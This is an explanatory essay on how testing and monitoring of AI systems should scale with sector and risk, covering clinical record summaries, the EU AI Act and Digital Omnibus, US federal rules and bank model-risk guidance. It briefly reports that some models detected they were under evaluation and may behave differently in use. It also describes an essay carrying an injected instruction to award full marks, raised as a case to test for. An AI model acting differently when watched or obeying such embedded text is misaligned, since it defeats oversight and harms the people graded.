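# How testing and monitoring of AI systems should vary with sector and risk

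## What testing and monitoring of AI systems involve

People test and monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system to find out whether it does its job and what harm it causes. Pre-deployment testing happens before the system is put to real use. Monitoring is the repeated measurement of its inputs, outputs and effects during use. Both take money and time. AI systems range from spam filters to software that helps radiologists read mammograms, and few people think they all need the same scrutiny. Deciding how much scrutiny each system needs, and what kind, is harder.

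What testing and monitoring involve depends first on a system's intended use, meaning the task, users, setting and population it is offered for. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Under that definition, a system's performance can be judged only against a particular purpose.

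### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component of an AI system. For example, a large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A system is the model together with whatever makes it usable. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model likewise becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added.

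The software around a model can also cause failures. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a tool that Stanford Medicine in California built to let clinicians ask questions about a patient's electronic record. Its software collects the parts of the record that the user selects, picks an LLM according to the length of the text, and splits the text into chunks if it is still too long for that model. A summary may therefore lack a diagnosis because the model never received the page containing it, even if the model itself works correctly. To catch such faults, the Stanford team periodically retrieves the records of some test patients again. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that failures also arise in data collection and in the way components are joined,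 so a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) covers only some of what can go wrong.

The distinction also matters in law. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that rules such as the EU AI Act seek to give model providers and system providers different duties. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. Stanford would be both provider and deployer of ChatEHR, while the companies whose LLMs it runs on would be providers of general-purpose models. Such models can serve so many tasks that their makers do not know all the uses in advance, and none of those companies could have tested its model on Stanford's nursing notes.

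### Before and after deployment

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drawn from 87 papers and three workshops, gives several reasons why testing before deployment is not enough. Most of these tests run in controlled settings. The same input can produce different outputs between runs, and users do things that no tester tried. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Systems are also subject to drift, in which the data they receive, or the link between their outputs and real outcomes, changes over time.

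Monitoring finds a failure only after it has affected someone. That may be acceptable when the harm is small and easy to undo, but failures that could cause serious harm need to be found mainly by testing before use, even if the tests are imperfect.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring broadly, as any measurement made after a system goes into operation. Shah and colleagues divide their own monitoring into system integrity (do the jobs run without errors?), performance (are the outputs accurate?) and impact (does anything improve as a result?). Results can differ widely across the three, so a team that checks only for crashed jobs can miss a lack of impact. ChatEHR's automated jobs ran more than 7,500 times with few errors. One of them looks for hospital patients who might benefit from hospice care, and 81% of clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was positive. Yet only 20% of the patients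 whom clinicians confirmed as suitable were then referred.

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its intended use requires, in the setting where people will use it. Suppose a specification requires summaries of under 300 words that list every current medication. A system that produces them passes verification, but if the doctors also needed to know why a colleague stopped a drug last month, it fails validation because the specification omitted that requirement. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, a proposed method for evaluating AI in real settings, use a definition of testing and evaluation that covers both checks. They argue that current practice neglects validation because it measures a model's output in isolation and seldom measures what people then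 do with that output.

Machine-learning engineers call the data on which they tune a model "validation data". The Act uses the term in the same way and reserves "testing data" for independent evaluation before sale. "Validation" can also mean confirming that a system is fit for use, which a good score on validation data does not do.

### Reliability, fairness, safety and compliance

People who ask whether an AI system "works" may be asking any of four questions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising, gives standard definitions for two of them, reliability and safety. A system is reliable if it can perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

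Fairness concerns whether a system's benefits and errors fall unequally on different people without good reason. It is hard to define precisely, and NIST acknowledges that ideas of fairness vary between cultures and applications. A system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unfair if people with disabilities can't use it. Compliance concerns whether the system meets the laws and regulations that apply to it. This can change even when the system doesn't, because laws differ between jurisdictions and are amended over time.

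COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows that a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, wrongly marking more of them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Calibration is one possible standard of fairness, and it is also much of what a judge would mean by a reliable score.

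Both sides can be right about the same data, as an example with invented numbers shows. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 500 people, and 300 of them reoffend. In group B, 200 of 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 200 people, and 120 of them reoffend. In both groups, 60% of flags are correct and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. But among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly flags 200 of 500 in group A, or 40%, and 80 of 800 in group B, or 10%. This gap comes from the different rates of reoffending, not from a malfunction, and more data would not close it. Someone has to decide which standard the tool must meet before anyone can test whether it does. No one can tell from these percentages whether a court may lawfully use such a score.

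### What raises and lowers risk

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. The simplest way is to multiply them, but then a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, and many people would not consider those risks equal. NIST gives more weight to severity, calling for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process for risks of serious injury or death.

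Neither quantity is easy to know for a new system, so regulators look at features they can observe. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lists the criteria that the Commission must weigh before adding a use to the Act's high-risk category. Two of the criteria related to severity are whether anybody can correct or reverse the outcome and how many people the harm could reach. Under the Act, no harmful effect on health, safety or fundamental rights may count as easily reversible. Scale matters more for software than for a human professional, because a flaw in a widely used system repeats wherever the system runs, whereas two doctors tend to make different mistakes. The list also covers how much people depend on the result, for instance when they have no practical way to opt out.

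An error is more likely to cause harm when a system acts autonomously than when it only makes suggestions, because a person can step in before a suggestion takes effect. Article 7 accordingly takes the possibility of human override into account. How much protection this gives depends on whether the person notices the error in time, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were simulated,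 so the percentages do not carry over to a working clinic, but they cast serious doubt on whether a human reviewer is a dependable safeguard.

Human review works much better for clinical notes. *For the record*, a survey of speech tools for such notes, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A likely explanation is that someone checking a transcript can compare it with what was said, while the radiologists had to judge better than a source they had learned to trust. According to the survey, omissions are harder to catch than mistakes because the reader has to notice what is missing.

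### One model, two uses

Suppose a hospital licenses one LLM both to draft internal emails for office staff and to summarise patient records for doctors before appointments.

For the emails, the person best placed to spot an error is the person at the keyboard, who knows what the message should convey. If a mistake slips through, a colleague writes back to ask, and a second email repairs the damage. The German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, puts spam filters and customer-service chatbots among the uses that carry no or minimal rules under the Act, and routine email drafting looks like a close neighbour. A short trial with a few staff and an easy way to report problems would probably do. (An email that tells an employee the outcome of a disciplinary hearing is another matter. The intended use has shifted, even though the software has not.)

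A doctor, by contrast, reads a summary because there is no time to read the record, so the person responsible for catching errors lacks the information to do it. Errors can also spread. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), on work at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London, points out that clinicians may reuse such summaries in later documents and in conversations with patients. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries, most of them favourable. One summary, however, had changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe". A one-word error like this matters more in a medical summary than in an email about a building delay, where a phone call would resolve it.

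Testers check many of the same things in both jobs. They check whether the text contains anything its source does not support, whether it leaves out something the reader needed, whether the system still behaves the same way after the vendor updates the model, and whether the result is better or worse than what people produce unaided. The last check is easy to forget in medicine, where the system should be compared with a busy clinician rather than with a perfect summary. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated general-practice records. Raters scored the AI's summary above the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases and found errors in both kinds of summary.

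Sector and risk affect how serious an error must be to count, how rare errors must be, and how thoroughly testers must look for them. An analysis of 719 summaries that ChatEHR produced at Stanford found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the patient record contradicted or did not support. That rate would be a nuisance in email drafts, but it is a safety concern in patient records. The analysis also could not detect omissions, because it only checked the claims in each summary against the record. *OmitEHR* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewing summaries of hospital stays confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary across 25 admissions. The two figures should not be added together, since they come from different systems and different kinds of summary, but a hospital that tracked only unsupported claims could miss the more common failure.

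Results also vary with the test method. *CARE* (2026) cites omission rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole patient encounters. Success with one kind of summary also does not carry over to another. In Stanford's early pilots, two-thirds of the summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses. The pilots were small (the clinic's covered 29 patients and three physicians), but the gap is wide enough that a general claim that the model can summarise records is too broad to test.

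### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can support a claim about an AI system, and they establish different things:

- Theory shows what must follow if certain assumptions hold, as in the arithmetic on false positives above.
- Tests on recorded data show how often a system gives the right answer on cases that somebody has already collected and labelled.
- Controlled trials show whether using the system changes results for the people in the trial, compared with not using it.
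- Audits show whether a system met a stated criterion when the auditor looked; a bias audit measures whether its results differ between groups of people.
- Field observation shows what happens in real use, including failures that nobody thought to test for, though it is often weak on causes.
- Capability tests show what a general-purpose model is able to do, including things that its provider would rather it could not. They are better at proving that an ability exists than that it is absent.

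In practice, tests that take less work are more common. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, all of which tested their models on their own data. Two also carried out external validation, which is a test on data from a place or time not used to build the model, and one analysed the risks to patients.

The text of a law or standard is evidence of what legislators or regulators require, but not of whether those requirements work. The Act's conformity assessment, for example, is a process for demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Even if providers complete it honestly and in full, trials, audits or observation in the field are needed to establish whether systems that pass go on to hurt fewer people.

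## The EU AI Act and other rules that span sectors

Most rules on testing apply to a single sector, such as banking or medical devices. A few apply across sectors, and the EU AI Act goes further than most of them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page calls it the first comprehensive law on AI anywhere. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows the amended text in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

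### How the Act sorts systems

The Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the use of software that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet many requirements. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. For example, makers of chatbots must let people know that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. The Act leaves everything else largely unregulated.

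The levels can overlap, so a chatbot with a high-risk use has to meet both sets of duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The high-risk classification matters most for testing and monitoring, because the Act does not require providers of other systems to find out how often those systems are wrong.

An AI system can count as high-risk through product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed the term "safety component". Software that only adds convenience or improves efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

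The other way a system can qualify as high-risk is through its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Classification by this route depends on what the provider intends the system for, whatever its technology.

A listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Under Article 6, this exemption can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. In a school, software that sorts scanned exam papers by question number would probably be exempt because its task is narrow. A tool that compares a teacher's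 finished marks with that teacher's usual pattern might also be exempt, provided that it doesn't replace the marks without proper human review. Any listed system that profiles people remains high-risk, so many tools that follow individual pupils over time are not exempt.

Providers make this judgement themselves. They must write down their reasons, which authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

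### One exam-grading system, from design to incident report

Suppose a company develops software that grades essays in a school-leaving exam, and a public exam board wants to buy it. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and the Commission gives exam scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The exemption doesn't apply because the grade is itself the decision.

The company's first job is risk management under Article 9. It has to identify the risks of normal use and of foreseeable misuse, such as a school using the essay grader for history coursework. It also has to consider the effect on people under 18, who make up most of the candidates. Any risk that remains after design changes and other safeguards must be acceptable, but the Act does not specify how to judge that.

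Article 9 then requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. To use invented numbers, the company might decide that the software's grade must be within one grade of two examiners' agreed grade on 97% of essays, and on 95% of essays by pupils who speak another language at home. If the test gives 97.5% overall but 91% for the second group, the software fails. Had the company chosen its measures after seeing the results, it could have reported only the 97.5%. Setting the measures and thresholds first prevents this, but a company can still set lenient thresholds or leave out the language group.

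The rules on data make that omission harder to defend. Under Article 10, the test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and the company must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Finding those biases may require data on pupils' ethnicity or health conditions. The amended Act lets providers process such data for this purpose under strict conditions, for example that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough.

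Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It sets no figure, and a single figure would be odd because the article covers both exam graders and the safety components of water supplies. The company must instead declare in the instructions for use what accuracy it measured and how, so that the exam board can hold the company to it. The system must also resist attempts to manipulate it. For example, a pupil might write an instruction in an essay telling the language model that grades it to award full marks, so the tests should include essays like that.

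Article 12 also requires the system to keep automatic logs that help people spot risky situations, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A board that hears appeals a year after the exam would need to keep them longer.

The company then carries out the conformity assessment, which it can do itself for an exam grader. Article 43 prescribes internal control for every listed use outside biometrics, with no role for a notified body (an approved outside assessor). The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses later. Until it does, the company must sign a declaration of conformity, apply the CE mark, register the system and keep the paperwork for ten years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

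The table shows how the assessor and the starting date vary between types of high-risk system, according to the text in Osborne Clarke.

| Type of system | Who assesses conformity | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric uses in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; it may then assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
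| Other uses in Annex III, such as exam grading | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product's own law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Annex I, Section B, such as cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the product's own law prescribes | When the sector's rules take up the AI requirements (for machinery, by 2 August 2028) |

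The exam board has duties as the software's deployer. As a public body, it must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before first use, and register that use. Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and tell pupils that AI is involved in their grades. If the board has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities.

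Human oversight looks like the weakest part of this chain. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. An examiner who sees the software's grade before reading the essay is in much the same position. Having examiners grade a random sample without seeing the software's grades would be a better check. The Act allows a board to do this but doesn't specifically require it.

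Article 72 also requires the company to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, through a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. The Commission was originally to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility makes sense for an AI exam grader, whose useful data arrive in bursts after each exam session, but it also makes companies' monitoring harder to compare.

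If something goes badly wrong, Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting it to the authorities:

- 15 days after the company becomes aware of a serious incident, as the general limit;
- 10 days if a person has died;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning roughly an unlawful act that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

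These are outer limits, and the company must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link sooner. For exam grading, deciding what counts as a serious incident is harder. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Software that marked down pupils of one ethnic group could well meet the last of these, and if the same fault appeared in several countries, the two-day limit might apply. Software that gave thousands of pupils random grades, with no pattern by group, might meet none of them, even though some of those pupils would lose university places. For such faults, the company's own monitoring and complaints from pupils matter more than the incident rules.

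### What has started and what has not

None of the high-risk duties apply to the exam-grading company yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. All the prohibitions except the newest have applied since February 2025.

Sources disagree on when the EU adopted this change. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 8 July 2026, which is defensible because the regulation carries that date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May, which matches no step in the official record. The regulation records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch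 im Rat verabschiedet* (2026) reports the same two dates. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

The lack of harmonised standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission has requested from the European standards bodies and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

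The first one, EN 18286, is now available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its harmonised status to 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the policies and procedures a provider uses to run its work, and is not specific to any sector. The exam-grading company can use it to organise its testing, but it does not explain how to measure whether an essay grade is right. The other standards were still in development in October.

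Much of the Act's practical meaning depends on those standards, because its articles often require only that measures be "appropriate". The people who write the standards therefore have considerable influence over how much testing Europe requires. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more open. If the standards remain late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" instead.

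The Omnibus also changed how the Act applies to products already under sector law. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered cars, trains and aircraft. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, so the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, including medical devices, the Commission can waive individual requirements of the Act where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. If a product needs outside assessment only for an issue such as radio interference, that assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk.

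A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start to apply to it also need not comply until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that once one unit has been lawfully sold, this concession covers later units of the same type and model. If the exam-grading company makes its first sale to a private school in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged software to private schools without meeting any high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The concession rewards providers for selling early and then leaving a system unchanged. It may matter less for an exam grader than for a machine with AI built in, because software rarely stays unchanged for long.

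### Too little relief, or lost protection

In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. They got a delay of sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data-law site, judged that the relief apart from the delay was somewhat more limited than expected, and the National Law Review warned organisations against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The requirements for risk management, testing and logging are almost unchanged, so companies that found them too heavy in 2025 will still have to meet them.

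Civil-society groups saw the opposite problem. In November 2025 more than a hundred of them, together with trade unions, called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms, which included the proposed delay, a historic rollback of digital rights. In the exam case, the delay means that until December 2027 the Act gives a pupil no assurance that anybody tested the grader against a threshold, kept logs or watched for bias. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they mostly help people who already suspect that something went wrong.

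The European Parliament and Council defend the delay by arguing that late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment arrangements made compliance costlier than expected. This is persuasive for biometric systems, where a provider without standards to follow must find a notified body. It is less persuasive for exam grading and the other uses that providers assess themselves, because a company can choose thresholds, test against them and keep logs without a harmonised standard. It can't be sure that an authority will later agree that it did enough. That uncertainty is a real burden, but the EU could have let the duties begin and reduced the uncertainty with a period of lenient enforcement.

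### American rules for federal agencies

The United States has no comparable general law. Its nearest equivalent, which binds only the federal government, is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption for a particular system.

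For such uses, an agency must run tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world results, and complete an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system for harm and poor performance, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. It also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement, for instance if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations.

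The memorandum differs from the Act mainly in who does the testing. Under the Act, most of it falls to the provider, who knows how the system works and may sell it to hundreds of customers. The memorandum makes the agency responsible, which knows the caseload and the people affected but may have no access to the model. Agencies are therefore allowed to test a system by sending it queries and studying the answers. The memorandum wouldn't cover a state exam board that bought the essay grader, because the board isn't a federal agency.

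NIST's risk framework, the source of the earlier definitions of reliability and safety, is voluntary and open to any organisation. It organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The exam-grading company could use the framework to plan its tests, but not to determine whether 97% is good enough.

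### Are listed uses a good guide to risk?

The main objection to the Act's design is that listing uses is a poor substitute for estimating risk. A system falls under Annex III because of its use, without anyone measuring how likely or severe the harm from that particular system would be.

The list can reach too far in education. The entry that covers the school-leaving exam also covers systems whose results steer a pupil's learning, so it includes a weekly vocabulary quiz that decides which words to practise next. If the quiz chooses badly, the pupil loses a few minutes. The quiz can be exempt only if it fits one of the four situations and does not build a profile of each pupil.

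The Act can fall short in hospitals because Annex III has no entry for summarising patient records. The summary tool discussed earlier is high-risk only if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess. If it falls outside medical-device law, the Act treats it much like the email assistant running on the same model. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding uses outside those areas requires new legislation.

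The European Parliament and Council have accepted part of this criticism. They narrowed the definition of "safety component", saying the old one risked extending high-risk status "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach".

The main argument for lists is legal certainty. A company can read Annex III before it writes any code and budget for the testing, and an exam board can read it before buying a system. An authority can act against an untested exam-grading system without first having to prove how dangerous such systems are. A rule based on estimated risk would also be circular for new systems, because the estimate would decide whether a system had to be tested, but nobody knows its failure rate until it has been tested. The provider would make the first estimate and would save money if it were low.

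The Act provides less certainty in practice than this suggests. The exemption depends on whether a risk is "significant" and whether an influence is "material", and providers are the first to judge both. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 with examples of systems that do and do not qualify, and the Omnibus cites late guidance as one reason for postponing the duties. The American memorandum has a similar weakness, because agencies decide whether an output was a "principal basis" for a decision.

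The objection is weaker because the list mostly determines whether the duties apply, not how much testing a system gets. The duties vary with the system: thresholds must suit its intended purpose, and oversight and monitoring must be proportionate to its risk. The provider of a vocabulary quiz that ends up in the high-risk group could meet them with much lighter tests than a school-leaving exam would need, though it would still have to do the paperwork. The list is therefore defensible as a trigger. Its gaps are a more serious fault than its excesses, because providers can test an over-included system less but need not test an omitted one at all. However, the exam-grading company can't use the list to decide where its own tests should fall between a light check and a full trial.

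## How bank regulators scale checks to a model's importance

US bank regulators ask each bank to judge how much each of its models matters to its business, and to check the important ones more thoroughly. They don't work from a list of high-risk uses. Banks use models to estimate loan losses, score applicants and spot suspicious payments, and many of these models are statistical formulas far simpler than an LLM.

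In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

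### From exposure and purpose to materiality

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules. It defines model risk as the potential for financial harm, for instance from decisions that rely on a model's output.

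Some of a model's risk is inherent, and grows with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions behind it, and gaps or errors in its data. The rest depends on how the bank uses the output. Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio it is used for. Assessing purpose takes judgement, but models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

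Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets has lent $20 billion of it as mortgages to 80,000 households. One of its models estimates how many of them will default in the next year, and the bank uses the estimate to decide how much money to set aside for losses. Another forecasts how many customers will visit each branch, so that managers can plan staffing. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

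If the first model predicts that 1% of borrowers will default, and the bank loses a quarter of the loan each time, it should expect to lose $50 million. If the true rate is 2%, the loss is $100 million and the bank has set aside only half of what it needs. By contrast, if counter staff cost $30 million a year and the footfall forecast runs 5% too high, the bank wastes at most about $1.5 million, and branch managers would probably notice idle staff within weeks. The default model also serves a more important purpose, because the bank uses it to manage a financial risk. The default model is therefore material, while the bank could reasonably call the footfall forecast immaterial.

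A model is material if it has either high exposure or an important purpose. A model that predicts defaults on a much smaller loan book could therefore need rigorous checks if the bank relied on it to meet a regulatory requirement. The agencies give no formula or cut-off for materiality, so two banks could classify the same model differently, and the agencies accept that sometimes they should.

A less important model can have higher inherent risk. The footfall forecast might be a neural network trained on weather reports and local events, while the default model is a short equation with a dozen inputs. The forecast would then be more likely to go wrong in ways that nobody understands, but its overall risk would stay low because little depends on it.

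For an immaterial model, the agencies suggest that risk management may consist of identifying the model and monitoring its performance and the conditions under which it could become material. The bank could list the footfall forecast in its inventory of models, compare the forecasts with door counts once a month, and write down what would make the model material, such as executives using it to choose which branches to close. A model that predicts next week's visits well may be useless for predicting visits in five years, and closing a branch is hard to reverse. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and they call for further analysis whenever a bank extends a model to a new use.

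Classifying models one at a time can also miss risks they share. If the default model and the model that values repossessed houses rely on the same forecast of house prices, a forecast that is too high makes both wrong. The bank would then face more defaults than it expected and lose more on each. The agencies therefore advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well.

### Checking a material model

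The agencies want "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight" for material models, and they describe three parts of validation.

Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining how the developers built the model, including their assumptions, choice of data and own tests. In the default model, they might find that the developers used only loans from 2013 to 2019, when US house prices were rising. A borrower who lost a job in those years could usually sell the house and repay the loan, so the model may have learned little about what happens when prices fall. Testing it on loans from 2007 to 2010 (an out-of-time test) would probably reveal the problem, but testing it on other loans from 2013 to 2019 (an out-of-sample test) wouldn't. When a model has too little theory behind it to examine this way, the agencies suggest using measures of interpretability, which help show how the model reaches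 its results, or comparing it with other models.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. An estimated default rate of 1% means 800 defaults among the 80,000 households. Suppose 1,000 households default. If households defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 60. The model may therefore be wrong, but a single factory closure can also cause hundreds of defaults, so the reviewers have to find out which is the cause. The bank sets its own thresholds for acceptable performance, and if errors persistently exceed them, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

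Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Defaults take months to show up, so the bank would also want to watch for earlier signs, such as a rising share of self-employed borrowers. How often the bank checks the model depends on the model's materiality and how quickly new data arrive. While it repairs a faulty model, the bank can apply an "overlay", a manual correction such as adding $20 million to the reserve.

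These checks depend on who does them. The agencies call for "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts throughout the model's life. These experts need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. A junior analyst who spots the missing years of falling prices but can't delay the model's launch has the expertise but not the standing. The banking rules and the EU AI Act both leave the main assessment inside the organisation, but the Act lets the exam-grading company described earlier assess its own product without such a critic.

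The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its staff. This helps smaller banks, which can ask a qualified person from another team instead of creating a validation department. It also makes an examiner's job harder, because the examiner has to understand the models well enough to judge the review and can't just check that a department exists.

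Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. After a hurricane, a bank might let borrowers skip payments for three months, and its old model might treat every skipped payment as a sign of default. The bank could use a corrected version before validating it. In such cases the agencies advise banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, the bank might use the corrected model to set reserves but not to decide on new loans. The agencies set no deadline for finishing the validation, so a temporary exception could last a long time.

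Many banks buy models instead of building them, and a vendor may refuse to share its code, data or methods. The agencies still consider validation part of sound practice, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. The bank can run a vendor's model for predicting loan defaults on its own past loans, compare the predictions with actual repayments, and repeat the comparison while the model is in use. If it customises the model, it should document and evaluate the changes. Testing a model without seeing how it was built works better for outcomes analysis than for assessing conceptual soundness. If the vendor won't reveal which years its data cover, the bank may discover only when house prices fall that the data include no earlier fall.

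### The limits of SR 26-2

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business outside traditional community banking.

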